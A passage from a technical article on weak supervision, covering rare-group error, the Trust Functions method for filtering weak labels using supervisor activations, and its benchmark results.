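Li and Cai show how large the effect can be with noiseless labels. Suppose there are ten groups, and the best weights depend on a separate unknown value for each. Learning nothing about a group adds 1 to the overall squared error. If each group makes up 10% of the data, 100 labels reduce the expected excess error from 10 to about 0.0003. If each makes up 0.1%, the best possible method with 100 labels still has an expected excess error of about 9.05 in the worst case. The relevant averages over the unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell the two cases apart.

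The rare groups matter this much only because the squared error on each of their items is about 1,000. When errors in a rare group are no larger than elsewhere, missing the group hardly affects the average. But average error may be the wrong measure if, for example, the group consists of patients with a dangerous disease. A developer who can recognize such groups in advance should deliberately label some items from each.

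### Trusting single labels

One weight per supervisor treats all of that supervisor's labels alike. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead estimate whether each label is correct:

1. A weak supervisor answers questions from a dataset that has correct labels.
2. A small network reads the supervisor's internal activations at the end of each answer and learns to predict whether the answer is right.
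3. The supervisor labels new questions, and the network gives each label a trust score.
4. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

In the main test, the network trained on MMLU questions and then filtered labels for five other sets of multiple-choice questions. The supervisors were OLMo2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and the eight students had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Each method selected the same number of training items. These are the students' average accuracies, with the five question sets also split into two groups:

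| Training labels | All five sets | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA | SciQ, SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.6% | 66.3% | 66.9% |
| Weak, chosen at random | 71.8% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Weak, two supervisors agree | 72.0% | 71.1% | 73.4% |
| Weak, supervisor most confident | 73.4% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| Weak, highest trust scores | 74.2% | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| Correct | 74.3% | 73.8% | 74.9% |

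Trust scores did almost exactly as well as correct labels. They also beat agreement between two supervisors for all eight students, by 0.9 to 4.2 points. Agreement was hardly better than choosing at random. The fourth row shows a much simpler filter, the supervisor's confidence after it has seen five worked examples, which came within a point of the trust scores.

The split matters because the network had probably seen many of the questions in the first group. According to GitCode's *Dataset Card for MMLU*, MMLU's training questions include some from ARC and OpenBookQA. The trust scores' AUC was at least 0.996 on the three sets in that group, compared with 0.69 to 0.85 on SciQ and SocialIQA. The comparison with correct labels still holds there, but the lead over agreement shrinks to 1.5 points and the lead over confidence to 0.2.

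In mathematics, the clearest result came from a Llama student with 8 billion parameters and a supervisor with 1 billion. The student scored 45.8% before training. Random weak labels reduced this to 43.0%, while filtered ones raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from correct labels.

The results on chess puzzles were less consistent. The largest Qwen student scored 44.1% with filtered labels and 39.9% with correct ones, but two OLMo students did 12 and 13 points worse with filtered labels. The Qwen student's advantage came mostly from the choice of puzzles, since it still scored 43.6% when Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles and replaced the weak labels with correct ones. The students given correct labels in the main comparison trained on randomly chosen puzzles, so their scores aren't an upper limit.

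Trust functions reduce the need for labels from the new data, but they need many labels from other data. On chess puzzles, the AUC of the trust scores was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The main tests on multiple-choice questions and mathematics also used correct labels from the new data to decide how many items to keep. As an alternative, Uzunoğlu and colleagues set the cutoff with a labelled sample of the new data. With 3,000 labelled puzzles, they kept 16% of the weak labels and held the share of wrong ones below 10%.

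The network also has to train on the same kind of task it will score. When it trained on chess puzzles and then scored answers to multiple-choice questions, the AUC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Training on MMLU gave 0.92, but about 0.81 on the two question sets that don't appear to overlap with MMLU.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | Correct labels needed | Typical cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
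| Agreement between supervisors, or RAVEN | None to update the weights | Supervisors share a mistake |
| Ranking or stacking | Dozens to more than 1,000 from the target data | Supervisors are too similar, or the sample misses rare cases |
| Trust functions | Thousands from a related dataset | The task format changes |

Trust functions also require access to a supervisor's activations, so they cannot be used with models that return only text. Uzunoğlu and colleagues filtered the labels of one supervisor at a time and left combining several supervisors to future work.

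Agreement can't reveal a mistake that every supervisor makes, so Ahn recommends using AGORA to supplement human evaluation, not replace it, when the stakes are high. Even a sample of correct labels too small to fit weights can reveal a large shared error. If a panel seems to be 90% accurate but is really 66% accurate, as in the example of supervisors that prefer longer answers, correct labels for 50 randomly chosen examples would show about 17 mistakes instead of the expected 5.
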